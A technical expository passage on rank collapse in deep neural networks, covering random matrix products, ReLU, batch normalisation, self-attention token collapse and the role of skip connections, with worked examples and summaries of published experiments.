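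The singular value decomposition explains this. It writes the product P of the first L matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces, so that

Px = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

where the σ's are the singular values in decreasing order, the v's are perpendicular input directions and the u's are perpendicular output directions. Once σ₁ is much larger than the rest, every output lies close to the line through u₁. Each new layer moves u₁, but v₁ settles down as the network gets deeper. All that survives of an input is the single number v₁·x. As Daneshmand and colleagues point out, the direction that remains depends only on the weights.

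### How fast one direction takes over

Each singular value of the product grows or shrinks roughly exponentially with depth. The average logarithmic growth per layer is a Lyapunov exponent:

μᵢ = lim (1/L) ln σᵢ as L → ∞

The ratio σ₂/σ₁ then shrinks by a factor of about exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)) per layer, and this factor takes the place of the eigenvalue gap. Exact values of the exponents are rare, but Forrester (2012), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, quotes a formula that Newman found for square matrices of width d with independent standard normal entries:

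μᵢ = ½ [ln 2 + ψ((d − i + 1)/2)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Networks use smaller weights, but multiplying every matrix by a constant adds the same amount to every exponent, so the differences between exponents don't change.

The formula comes from tracking how lengths and areas grow. A Gaussian matrix treats all directions alike, so the growth rate doesn't depend on the starting vector. One layer turns a vector of length one into d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the average logarithm of the new length is μ₁. The area of the parallelogram between two vectors grows at the rate μ₁ + μ₂. This area is the length of one side times the height. The height can extend only into the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to that side, so it grows slightly more slowly than the side does, and the formula for μ₂ contains d − 1 instead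 of d.

For large z, ψ(z) is close to ln z − 1/(2z), an expansion given in *On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices* (2013). Substituting it gives

μ₁ − μ₂ ≈ ½ [ln(d/(d − 1)) + 1/(d − 1) − 1/d] ≈ 1/(2d)

The second singular value therefore falls to 1% of the first after about 2d × ln 100 ≈ 9.2d layers, which is about 1,200 layers at width 128. The table uses the exact digamma values.

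| Width | Factor per layer | Layers to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 32 | 0.984 | 281 |
| 128 | 0.996 | 1,165 |
| 1,024 | 0.9995 | 9,418 |

Most directions disappear much sooner. For i = d/2, the formula implies that the singular value shrinks relative to the largest by a factor of about √½, or 0.71, per layer, whatever the width. Half of the singular values therefore fall below 1% of the largest within about 14 layers. The singular values of the last few remaining directions change at such similar rates that separating them takes a depth proportional to the width.

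Feng and colleagues obtain the same ratios for a network whose layers have independent Gaussian Jacobians. They also state a version for other distributions, in which at least the smallest singular values vanish exponentially relative to the largest. That version needs a further condition, because as stated it would cover random orthogonal matrices, whose products are also orthogonal and so have all singular values equal to one.

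### Orthogonal weights

Researchers noticed the problem in deep linear networks before they called it rank collapse. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, examined the usual initialization, which draws independent weights with variance 1/d and keeps the length of a typical vector the same on average. They computed products of such matrices at width 1,000 and found that, as depth grew, most singular values became vanishingly small while a few became very large. A typical vector kept its length only because enormous growth in a few directions offset the shrinkage in the rest.

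Saxe and colleagues proposed starting each layer from a random orthogonal matrix instead. They trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, choosing the best learning rate for each depth. The number of training steps needed grew with depth when the weights were independent and random, but levelled off when they were orthogonal. These networks were 1,000 units wide, so even at 100 layers they were far from having a single dominant direction. But by Newman's formula, half of the singular values would be around 10⁻¹⁵ times the largest, and error signals along those directions would be lost, so training can become harder long before the activations approach rank one.

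Saxe and colleagues wanted networks to have a property they named dynamical isometry, in which as many singular values of the network's Jacobian as possible lie close to one common value. Linear networks with orthogonal weights have this property exactly. For nonlinear networks, Saxe and colleagues multiplied orthogonal weights by a constant called the gain and used activation functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. In 100-layer networks, a gain below one made all the singular values tiny, and a gain above one made them very uneven. With a gain of exactly one, a substantial share stayed within a moderate range.

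### What ReLU adds

In an infinitely wide linear network with random weights, the angle between two inputs never changes, since μ₁ − μ₂ goes to zero. ReLU makes inputs align even at infinite width, because its outputs are never negative and so all activation vectors lie in the same orthant.

If two inputs are at right angles, a wide random layer gives each unit two independent normal numbers, one per input. After ReLU, the average product of the two numbers is 1/(2π) and the average square of either is 1/2. The cosine between the activation vectors is therefore 1/π, or 0.32. For inputs at any angle θ, Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the general rule:

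cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π

This is the correlation map for ReLU. Starting from a cosine of 0, it gives 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.61 after three, 0.87 after 10 and 0.97 after 32. By contrast, ten linear layers of width 128 would reduce the sine of the angle by only about 4% on average.

The angle θ shrinks more slowly as the vectors approach each other. When θ is small, each layer reduces it by about θ²/(3π), so it decays in inverse proportion to depth. This rate is closer to that of the defective matrix in the previous section than to the exponential convergence of ordinary power iteration.

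At finite width, random fluctuations restore the exponential decline. Jakub and Nica derive an approximation for small angles and wide layers:

ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/d

The middle term comes from the correlation map. The last term shrinks the angle by a factor of about exp(−1/d) per layer, compared with exp(−1/(2d)) in a linear network. The rate doubles because two nearly parallel inputs switch on nearly the same units, about half of the layer, so the layer acts on their difference like a linear layer of half the width. At width 128, the two terms are equal when the angle is about 4 degrees. The nonlinearity causes most of the shrinkage above that angle, and the random matrix product causes most of it below.

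Jakub and Nica checked a more precise version of the formula against 5,000 random networks of width 256, and it matched both the average and the spread of the angles over 30 layers. They also trained 45 architectures on three image datasets, ten times each. Networks with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy. However, training lasted only one pass through the data, and the architectures differed in depth and width, so the angle may not have caused the difference in accuracy.

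### Rank and learning on image data

Daneshmand and colleagues set out to show that rank collapse makes deep networks hard to train. They trained ReLU networks of width 128, with 1 to 32 hidden layers, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) for 75 passes through the data. They tuned the learning rate and repeated each run five times. Without batch normalisation, the rank of the last hidden layer before training collapsed as depth increased, and networks with more than about 10 layers learned essentially nothing. With batch normalisation, the rank stayed high and training accuracy fell only slightly by 32 layers.

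Rank affects learning through the gradients. In the output layer, the gradient for a unit's weights is the error on an example multiplied by the activation vector entering the layer. If all the activation vectors lie on one line, so do the gradients for all examples. The errors can still differ in size and sign, but the direction of the gradient carries no information about the picture. Daneshmand and colleagues call this directional gradient vanishing.

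They tested for rank collapse in VGG19, a 19-layer image network, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Without batch normalisation, the gradients for different pictures were perfectly aligned. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, training followed almost the same path. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold did not improve training, so they concluded that small gradients could not be the whole explanation.

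Two interventions tested whether the correlation was causal. One lowered the rank by keeping batch normalisation but drawing the initial weights from between 0 and 2/√d instead of between −1/√d and 1/√d. This keeps the variance the same but raises the average weight from zero to 1/√d. With this change, neither VGG19 nor ResNet-50, which has skip connections, could fit CIFAR-10.

This happens through a process similar to power iteration. The average part of each weight matrix has the same value in every entry, so it sends every input to a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1). At width 128 it stretches that direction by √128, or about 11.3, while the random part stretches no direction by much more than 1.2, so all layers share the same dominant direction. Batch normalisation cannot prevent this, because nearly every unit computes the same sum and rescaling each unit separately leaves them just as alike.

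To raise the rank, Daneshmand and colleagues trained networks without batch normalisation for a few steps before the real training began. Those steps used no labels and maximised the quantity

r = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

where the σ's are the singular values of the last hidden layer's activations over a batch. This is one when a single direction remains and d when d directions are equally strong. On CIFAR-10, with 10, 30 and 50 hidden layers of 128 units, depth slowed the pretrained networks much less, and the deep ones learned faster than networks with batch normalisation. On Fashion-MNIST at depth 32, 75 steps of pretraining gave a higher rank and faster learning than 25 steps. The networks that started with a higher rank mostly kept it during training.

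The experiment with positive weights isolates the effect of rank better than the pretraining experiment, because batch normalisation holds the scale of the activations fixed while the rank falls. The pretraining steps can change the size of the weights and biases as well as the rank, so part of their benefit could come from larger gradients.

### Why collapse came within about ten layers

Neither the linear estimate nor the ReLU map predicts a collapse this early. With the measuring routine's threshold of about 1/80,000, a linear Gaussian network of width 128 would still have a reported rank of roughly half its width after 32 layers, and would need about 2,850 layers to reach one. The ReLU map alone gives a cosine of 0.97 at 32 layers, which is far from rank one by this test.

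Daneshmand and colleagues used PyTorch, and its default settings are a likely explanation. The default weights are uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d, so their variance is 1/(3d). This is one sixth of the 2/d that ReLU networks need to keep their activations at a steady size. The paper does not describe the biases, but PyTorch normally draws them from the same range as the weights.

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, give a recursion for wide networks that makes it possible to test this. Let q be the variance of a unit's input over the random weights and biases, and let k be the covariance of the inputs that the same unit receives for two examples. Under the default settings, each layer computes

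q′ = q/6 + 1/(3d)

k′ = q f(k/q)/6 + 1/(3d)

where f is the ReLU correlation map. The weights pass on a sixth of the old variance, while the biases add the same amount to the variance and the covariance because they are identical for every example. After a few layers, five sixths of the variance comes from the most recent biases.

The table shows the cosines between the activations of two examples, assuming the inputs are at right angles, their entries have a mean square of one, and the input and every layer have width 128.

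| Layer | ReLU, no biases | ReLU, default weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.689 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.973 |
| 6 | 0.777 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.999996 |

From layer 6 on, the gap between the cosine and one shrinks about sixfold per layer. For a batch of 128 examples, the reported rank would reach one at around layer 13, or a little later because of finite-width fluctuations. The default initialisation is therefore enough to explain a collapse at roughly the depth where learning failed.

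The collapse requires both small weights and biases. Small weights without biases would leave the cosines in the middle column unchanged, because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. With weights of variance 2/d, biases of this size would barely matter, because the variance of the activations would stay hundreds of times larger than that of the biases. Together, small weights and biases cause a different kind of collapse from power iteration, in which the part of the activations that depends on the input fades and leaves a vector that the biases produce.

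The same small weights shrink the error signal by a factor of about √6 per layer during backpropagation, which compounds to nearly 8,000 over 10 layers and almost three trillion over 32. Vanishing gradients and rank collapse therefore occur together in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, and batch normalisation removes both. The hundredfold learning rate in the VGG19 test does not separate their effects either. If the layers of VGG19 shrink the signal at a similar rate, a factor of 100 makes up for only about five of them.

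### Skip connections of fixed strength

Daneshmand and colleagues also proved that a linear network with skip connections still collapses eventually. Each layer multiplies the activations by I + γW, where W has independent random entries with mean zero and variance one, and γ is a constant between zero and one. If the entries are Gaussian, the activations, divided by the norm of the matrix product, converge to rank one. For uniform entries, they proved this only along a subsequence of depths, though simulations suggest that it holds along the full sequence.

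The proof uses a classical theorem about random matrix products that requires two conditions. First, some product of matrices from the distribution must come arbitrarily close to rank one after rescaling. Second, the matrices must not all map the same finite collection of lines, planes or larger subspaces into itself. Orthogonal matrices fail the first condition because no product of them comes near rank one. Almost any other distribution with enough randomness satisfies both, so the theorem covers far more than Gaussian weights, but it doesn't give the rate of collapse.

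For Gaussian weights and small γ, the argument from lengths and areas gives the rate μ₁ − μ₂ ≈ γ² to second order. With γ = 0.01, the second singular value takes about 46,000 layers to fall to 1% of the first. Daneshmand and colleagues mention that making γ proportional to 1/L, where L is the depth, avoids the collapse. By this estimate, making it proportional to 1/√L is already enough, because the total separation over L layers, Lγ², then stays constant as the network gets deeper.

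### Why batch normalisation can help

As with a single repeated matrix, rescaling each input's vector cannot prevent alignment. If the activations form a matrix with one column per input, RMSNorm multiplies each column by a number. Batch normalisation instead multiplies each row, which holds one feature's values across the batch, and this changes the directions of the columns.

Suppose two inputs have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each feature by its root mean square over the two inputs, which is 10 for the first feature and 1 for the second, turns the activations into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. This shrinks the feature that the inputs share relative to the one in which they differ. Full batch normalisation also subtracts each feature's average over the batch, which removes any part that all inputs have in common, including the effect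 of biases.

Rescaling helps only when the features have different sizes. With activations of (11, 9) and (9, 11), both features have the same root mean square, so rescaling has no benefit. A random weight matrix then helps by mixing the features, so that some contain less of the common part than others.

Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, use an inequality that expresses this. They measure the isometry of a square activation matrix, which is the geometric mean of its squared singular values divided by their ordinary mean. Isometry is one if the inputs are at right angles with equal lengths and zero if they are linearly dependent. Normalising the rows multiplies it by at least

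1 + (variance of the row lengths)/(mean row length)²

so the isometry never falls, and it rises whenever the rows differ in length. If the isometry is exactly zero, however, it stays zero. Row scaling and matrix multiplication can enlarge a small difference between inputs but cannot create one.

### How much rank batch normalisation keeps

The main theorem of Daneshmand and colleagues says that linear networks with batch normalisation keep a rank of at least order √d at any depth. It counts the eigenvalues of M = HHᵀ/N that are at least τ, where H is the activation matrix, N is the batch size and τ is a threshold between zero and one. Averaged over infinitely many layers, this count is at least

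(1 − τ)² √((1 − α)d)

where α is a constant below one that depends on the long-run distribution of the activations.

The assumptions are fairly strict. The layers are linear and have a skip connection with a sufficiently small γ. The normalisation does not subtract the mean. The input has full rank, and the weights are independent, bounded and symmetric around zero, with variance one. The activations must also settle into a single long-run distribution. For the bound to grow as √d, α must not rise with width, which the paper checks by simulation but does not prove.

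The proof starts with the eigenvalues of M, which always add up to d because normalisation fixes the mean square of every feature at one. In the long run, the expected sum of their squares must stay the same from one layer to the next. Calculating how one layer changes that sum gives an upper bound of d²/(1 − α) on the expected sum of the eigenvalues' cubes. A standard inequality turns this into a bound on the sum of squares, and when that sum is small, a few eigenvalues cannot make up most of the total.

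The threshold is essential because random square matrices with continuous entries are almost always invertible, so with full-rank inputs the exact rank stays at d with or without batch normalisation. But the guaranteed number of directions above the threshold is small at practical widths. In the simulations α was below 0.9. If α were 0.9, the bound at width 128 and τ = ½ would be 0.9, which is less than one direction.

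The simulations are more encouraging than the bound. Daneshmand and colleagues simulated linear networks of width 8 to 256 with a million layers and found that the number of eigenvalues above ½ grew with the width d at least as fast as √d. This held even without a skip connection, a case the theorem does not cover. ReLU networks of width 32 also kept a rank above √32, or about 5.7, for 50,000 layers, although they left the proof for ReLU open. When they started from nearly parallel inputs, the small eigenvalues grew quickly from layer to layer while the largest one shrank.

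### The cost in gradient growth

A network that enlarges small differences between inputs has large derivatives. Yang and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks with batch normalisation, Gaussian weights and no skip connections, the gradients grow exponentially with depth. Changing the variance of the weights has no effect, because the normalisation cancels the change. The growth occurs for every nonlinear function under general conditions, though it is slower for functions that are closer to linear.

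This seems to conflict with the successful training of 32- and 50-layer networks by Daneshmand and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that after one step of gradient descent, the gradients at different layers become much more similar in size, unless they were initially large enough to cause numerical errors. This is enough for learning in moderately deep networks, but in very deep ones the first step already fails.

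Meterez and colleagues showed that the gradient's growth comes from combining batch normalisation with Gaussian weights. They replaced those weights with random orthogonal matrices and studied linear layers with a batch size equal to the number of features, again without subtracting the mean. If the inputs are linearly independent, the activations approach orthogonality exponentially fast with depth. Near orthogonality, the normalisation hardly changes the activations, and an orthogonal matrix does not change the size of a gradient. Each further layer therefore adds less to the gradient's growth, and the total stays bounded at any depth.

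The proved bound on the average logarithm of the gradient norm is useful because it does not depend on depth, although it grows with the fifth power of the width. In measurements on CIFAR-10, gradients stayed roughly constant with orthogonal weights and grew exponentially with Gaussian weights. Gradients also exploded with orthogonal weights when a batch contained repeated images, which make the inputs linearly dependent.

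High rank does not guarantee that a network preserves everything useful about its inputs. In the limit that Meterez and colleagues describe, the activations have full rank, but all inputs end up at right angles to each other, so the angles no longer show which inputs were similar at the start. Yang and colleagues find a related effect with Gaussian weights. For most common nonlinear functions, deep batch-normalised networks place the inputs of a batch in a highly symmetrical arrangement, and the gradients begin to grow exponentially as that symmetry appears.

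Nonlinear functions disturb the orthogonality at every layer, and the gradients start growing again. Meterez and colleagues countered this by multiplying the input of tanh or sine by a factor that decreases from layer to layer, so that the later layers become almost linear. With standard batch normalisation, networks of width 100 then reached similar training accuracy on CIFAR-10 across a wide range of depths. They did much better than purely linear networks, so the nonlinear functions still helped. In a 1,000-layer tanh network, the weight matrices in the middle layers stayed almost orthogonal throughout training, even though they were unconstrained and their gradients were not negligible. The method does not directly apply to ReLU, which has a kink at zero and does not become linear when its input is small.

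## Self-attention without skip connections

In a fully connected network with random weights, each layer's matrix has its own dominant eigenvector. Attention matrices also differ from layer to layer, but they share a dominant eigenvector, the one that gives every token an equal value, so self-attention is closer to power iteration. Once the tokens are similar, self-attention makes them identical much faster than power iteration would, because similar tokens produce attention matrices that average more evenly.

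### A fixed attention matrix

Suppose first that every layer uses the same attention matrix P. Each row of P sums to one, so averaging identical tokens leaves them unchanged. The all-ones vector **1** therefore satisfies P**1** = **1**, which makes it an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1.

Every eigenvalue of P other than 1 is smaller than 1 in magnitude. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) proves this using the largest entry, in magnitude, of an eigenvector. Multiplying by P replaces that entry with a weighted average of all the entries, which cannot be larger in magnitude, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude. Softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, makes every weight positive, so the average can match the largest entry in magnitude only if all the entries are the same.

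For example, take two tokens with the values 1 and 0, and let P have rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The values become 0.8 and 0.3 after one layer, 0.70 and 0.45 after two, and 0.613 and 0.581 after five. Their difference halves at each layer because the second eigenvalue is 0.5, and both values approach 0.6. The limit is above the plain average of 0.5 because the first token receives more attention.

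Real tokens are vectors, and each layer also multiplies them by a matrix of value weights W, so the token matrix X becomes PXW. This is the same update as in the linear graph network, with the attention matrix P in place of the graph's averaging matrix. The value weights can enlarge or shrink the vectors, but for nearly all weights the differences between tokens still vanish relative to the tokens' overall size.

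*Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) also proves that applying the same attention matrix repeatedly leads to a rank of at most one. The proof assumes real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, which attention matrices usually lack because token A can attend to token B more than B attends to A. For example, if three tokens are arranged in a circle and each gives 80% of its attention to the next one and 10% each to itself and the remaining token, the two smaller eigenvalues are complex, with absolute value 0.7. The tokens' values still converge to a common limit, but they oscillate on the way.

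*Centered Self-Attention Layers* proposes making each row of attention weights sum to zero instead of one. The all-ones vector then has eigenvalue zero, so each layer removes the component that all tokens share. This prevents the tokens from becoming identical, but repeatedly applying a fixed matrix of this kind would usually still leave a single pattern across them.

### When the matrix changes from layer to layer

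Because the all-ones vector is an eigenvector of every attention matrix, averaging also makes tokens more alike when the matrices differ. The second eigenvalue no longer gives the rate, since the other eigenvectors change with the matrix. The Dobrushin coefficient takes its place:

κ = 1 − (smallest overlap between two rows)

The overlap of two rows is the sum, over all columns, of the smaller of their two entries. Two tokens with identical attention weights have an overlap of one and receive the same average. In the example above, the overlap is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so κ is 0.5. Each averaging step multiplies the gap between the largest and smallest token values by at most κ.

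A coefficient below one at every layer does not guarantee collapse, because the coefficients could approach one so fast that their product stays above zero. Some proofs rule this out by assuming that every attention weight in every layer exceeds some ε. For N tokens, κ is then at most 1 − Nε. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) measured how loose this bound is for attention between image patches in three versions of DINOv2, an image transformer. The bound exceeded the true coefficient by 24 to 41% per layer on average, even with attention averaged over heads and inputs, which favours the bound. These errors compound with depth, so such a proof can show that tokens converge but greatly underestimate how fast.

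### How attention speeds up its own collapse

In a transformer, the attention weights depend on the tokens. The score of token j for token i is

xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d_qk

where W_QK is the product of the query and key weights, two learned matrices that turn tokens into the vectors to be compared, and d_qk is the length of those vectors. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum for its row.

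For example, suppose two tokens have the values 0.5 and −0.5, and all the weights and d_qk equal one. The first token's score is 0.25 for itself and −0.25 for the other, which gives attention weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Its new value is 0.1225, and by symmetry the other token's is −0.1225, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 0.245. At the next layer the scores are only ±0.015, so the attention weights are 0.507 and 0.493, and the gap falls to 0.0037. In general, a gap s becomes s × tanh(s²/4), which is close to s³/4 when s is small.

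| Layer | Gap, attention kept from the first layer | Gap, attention recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 4.7 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The middle column shows power iteration, where the second eigenvalue is 0.245 at every layer. In the last column, the second eigenvalue shrinks along with the gap.

Dong and colleagues proved a bound of this form for networks that consist only of self-attention. Let r be the token spread of the input and r_L the spread after L layers. With H attention heads per layer, the bound is

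r_L ≤ (4βH/√d_qk)^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) × r^(3ᴸ)

Here β is an upper bound, over all heads, on the norm of W_QK times the norm of the head's combined value and output weights. The norm of W_QK is its largest column sum of absolute values. For the other weights and the token spread, the norm is the geometric mean of the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values.

The exponent 3ᴸ comes from cubing the spread at every layer. If the constant in brackets is 1, a spread of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125, 0.002 and 7 × 10⁻⁹ after one, two and three layers. Halving the spread at every layer would take 26 layers to reach the same bound. Dong and colleagues call this rate doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

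### The proof

The proof begins by splitting the token matrix into a vector x that all tokens share and a remainder R:

X = 1xᵀ + R

The size of R is the token spread. Substituting this into the scores gives four terms, leaving out the division by √d_qk:

XW_QKXᵀ = 1(xᵀW_QKx)1ᵀ + RW_QKx1ᵀ + 1xᵀW_QKRᵀ + RW_QKRᵀ

The first two terms add the same number to every score in a row. This doesn't change the softmax output, because it multiplies every exponential in the row by the same factor, which the division cancels. The third term can differ between columns but is the same in every row, so it shifts every token's attention toward the same tokens. Only the fourth term can make the attention weights differ between rows. It contains R twice, so halving the spread cuts it to a quarter.

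If the fourth term were zero, every row of the attention matrix would equal the same weights qᵀ. Every token would then receive the same average, and the collapse would be complete after one layer. When the term is small but not zero, the proof bounds each row's difference from qᵀ by an amount proportional to the square of the spread.

Averaging leaves the shared vector unchanged and turns R into PR. Most of PR is 1qᵀR, which is again the same for every token. The part that differs between tokens is at most the deviation of P's rows from qᵀ, which is of order r², times R, which is of order r. The new spread is therefore of order r³. The value weights multiply it by at most their norm, and repeating the argument for each layer gives the theorem.

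This bounds the raw token spread, which would also fall if all the vectors shrank. But shrinking cannot explain the cubic rate, because fixed value weights normally multiply the shared vector by a roughly constant factor per layer. The shared vector therefore changes at most exponentially with depth, while the spread falls much faster. So the spread also goes to zero relative to the size of the tokens, unless the weights happen to cancel the shared vector.

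### How small the weights and the spread must be

Dong and colleagues give the condition for convergence as 4βH < √d_qk, for inputs of small spread. The theorem actually limits a combination of the two. Writing c for 4βH/√d_qk, each layer satisfies r′ ≤ c r³, which is the same as

√c r′ ≤ (√c r)³

The bound falls to zero if and only if √c r is below one, where r is the starting spread. With c = 0.5, which meets the stated condition, a starting spread of 2 gives a bound of 4 after one layer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the spread shrinks. With c = 4, which violates the condition, a starting spread of 0.4 gives a bound of 0.256 after one layer and 0.067 after two.

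In a revised version of the paper, Dong and colleagues add two qualifications. The fourth term of the scores must not vary by more than 1.256 within a row, because the proof uses the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + 2x, which fails for larger x. The constant also gains a factor γ that depends on the pattern of scores. If each of n tokens has a high score only for itself, γ is at least √n/2, or 5.7 for 128 tokens.

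These conditions are far from those of an ordinary network. A layer in BERT, a language model from 2018, has width 768 and 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. If a layer of this size has random weights with variance 1/768, c is about 400 even without γ. For 128 random tokens whose entries have a mean square of one, the spread in the paper's norm is about 285. The theorem would guarantee collapse only for a spread roughly 6,000 times smaller. It therefore describes how a collapse ends, once tokens are already very similar, but doesn't establish whether a network reaches that point.

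Collapse can still occur well outside the guaranteed range. In the two-token example, c is 4 and the spread in the paper's norm is 0.71, so the bound allows the spread to double at the first layer, but it actually falls to a quarter of its initial value. Dong and colleagues also call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse much more widely in practice.

Large weights, however, can prevent rank collapse. If the value weight in the two-token example is 2 instead of 1, each gap s becomes 2s × tanh(s²/4). A starting gap of 1 still shrinks to 0.49, then 0.059, then 0.0001, but a starting gap of 2 grows to 3.0, then 6.0, then 12. At the larger gap, attention is so selective that each token mostly copies itself, and the value weight then doubles the difference. A gap of 1.48 is the threshold, where the doubling offsets the averaging. Alman and Song (2025), in *Only Large Weights (And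 Not Skip Connections)*, interpret the theorem to mean that a network needs either skip connections or large weights to avoid rank collapse.

Even with a value weight of 1, a large starting gap can delay the collapse for many layers. If the gap starts at 4, the first layer shrinks it by only 0.07%, and it takes more than a hundred layers to fall below 1. A network of ordinary depth would therefore show almost no collapse.

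### Feedforward layers and normalisation

A feedforward layer applies the same function to every token, so identical tokens stay identical. But it can enlarge small differences between tokens by up to a factor of λ, its Lipschitz constant. Dong and colleagues show that adding feedforward layers replaces c with cλ in the bound and leaves the exponent unchanged.

The cubic rate therefore still applies, but it begins at a smaller spread. In the two-token example, all gaps shrink without a feedforward layer. If a feedforward layer multiplied every difference by 100, gaps larger than about 0.2 would grow, but smaller ones would still collapse. No fixed λ can keep sufficiently similar tokens from collapsing, because keeping a small gap s from shrinking takes a factor of about 4/s². Dong and colleagues add that a large λ makes a network more sensitive to small changes in its input and could make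 training harder.

They also argued that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reports that later work refuted this claim.

### Attention heads as paths

A layer with several heads adds up their results, and each head has its own attention matrix and weights. Multiplying out these sums over all layers turns the network into a sum over paths, where a path chooses one head in each layer:

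output = Σ P_path X W_path + 1bᵀ

P_path is the product of the attention matrices along the path, W_path is the product of the weights, and b collects all the biases. The biases add the same vector to every token, so they don't affect the token spread. Like each attention matrix, P_path has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one, so each path takes weighted averages of the original tokens.

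A network with L layers and H heads has Hᴸ paths, all of length L. Adding layers creates more paths, but each path also averages the tokens more times. The bound applies to the sum of all paths, so their growing number doesn't prevent the collapse.

A skip connection gives each path the option of bypassing a layer. The number of paths that pass through exactly l attention heads is then

(L choose l) × Hˡ

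Without skip connections, a network with 6 layers and 2 heads per layer has 64 paths, all of length 6. Adding skip connections raises the total to 729: 1 path of length 0, 12 of length 1, 60 of length 2, 160 of length 3, 240 of length 4, 192 of length 5 and 64 of length 6. Dong and colleagues hypothesise that the short paths prevent collapse, and that a transformer with skip connections works like an ensemble of shallow networks.

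Their argument that long paths contribute little is weaker with skip connections than without. They infer it from the theorem, which applies only when every attention matrix is computed from tokens that are already similar. With skip connections, all the paths share attention matrices that the network computes from its full activations. If the short paths keep those activations varied, the matrices can remain far from uniform averaging. A long path still multiplies many of these matrices, so its tokens tend to become alike, but only at the ordinary rate for products of attention matrices, not the cubic rate.

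In an appendix, Dong and colleagues compare the mix of path lengths in several well-known models. They suggest that models dominated by long paths may be less efficient. As possible support, they note that much smaller models had matched GPT-3, the most extreme case in their comparison. This evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways, and counting paths gives each one the same weight regardless of how much it contributes.

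### What the skip connection guarantees

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound for attention networks with skip connections. For infinitely many choices of weights, the token spread after any number of layers is at least as large as at the start, however small β is. The proof uses the path of length 0, which carries the input to the output unchanged and so preserves the spread if the attention branches add nothing that cancels it.

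In the simplest example, all the value weights are zero, so every branch outputs zero and the network returns its input. Small weights alone therefore do not guarantee collapse in a network with skip connections. The example does not rule out collapse for typical weights, or for a network that uses its attention layers.

With one head, the skip connection changes the upper bound from r′ ≤ c r³ to r′ ≤ c r³ + r. The new right-hand side is never smaller than r, so the bound can't show convergence, but it doesn't rule it out either. Dong and colleagues left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

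The guarantee also concerns the raw spread, which can hold steady while the differences between tokens shrink relative to what they share. Suppose the tokens share a large common vector, their attention is nearly uniform, and the value weights are the identity matrix. The attention branch then adds another copy of the common vector to each token, which doubles the shared part and leaves the differences unchanged. After ten such layers, the differences are about a thousand times smaller relative to the shared part.

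### Removing skip connections from language models

Dong and colleagues tested the theory on BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through each model and measured the token spread at every layer, divided by the norm of that layer's output. They used both trained and untrained weights, and compared complete transformers with versions that lacked skip connections, feedforward layers or both.

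All three models collapsed rapidly once the skip connections were removed. Feedforward layers did not seem to help, although the theory suggests they should. Dong and colleagues caution that these layers had learned to process activations from a network with skip connections, and that removing the connections drastically changes their input. They expect that retraining the models would slow the collapse.

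This caveat matters less for the untrained models, whose random weights had not adapted to any particular input, but those results apply only to random weights. Neither test shows what would happen in a network trained without skip connections from the start, which could have learned weights large enough to keep its token representations distinct.

*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) again found that the rank of the activations falls immediately without skip connections. It also multiplied attention matrices from trained transformers and measured how close the products came to rank one. Sinkhorn normalisation, which makes the columns of each matrix sum to one as well as the rows, slowed the decline in the early layers. This comparison worked only in models with skip connections, because without them the rank was too low from the outset. Sinkhorn normalisation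 leaves the all-ones vector with eigenvalue 1, so it can change the rate of averaging but not the uniform pattern that remains.

*Controllable AI* reproduces the results of an earlier experiment that varied the strength of the skip connection instead of removing it. Each layer multiplies the skip path by a constant before adding the branch. In ALBERT and the state space model Mamba, the tokens at the last layer collapse sharply when this constant is close to zero. They become distinct again as its absolute value grows, whether it is positive or negative. The recovery with negative constants fits the path picture, since reversing the sign of every token's vector does not make the tokens more alike. The Mamba result also shows that weakening the skip path can collapse tokens outside transformers.

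### One layer applied repeatedly

Skip connections could help a network by making it easier to train and by preventing rank collapse. Dong and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They trained a single transformer layer to move two points along opposite halves of a circle with a radius of 0.3. At each training step, the layer received the correct current positions and had to predict the next ones. This task is easy to learn even without skip connections, and they trained the layer until the error was close to zero.

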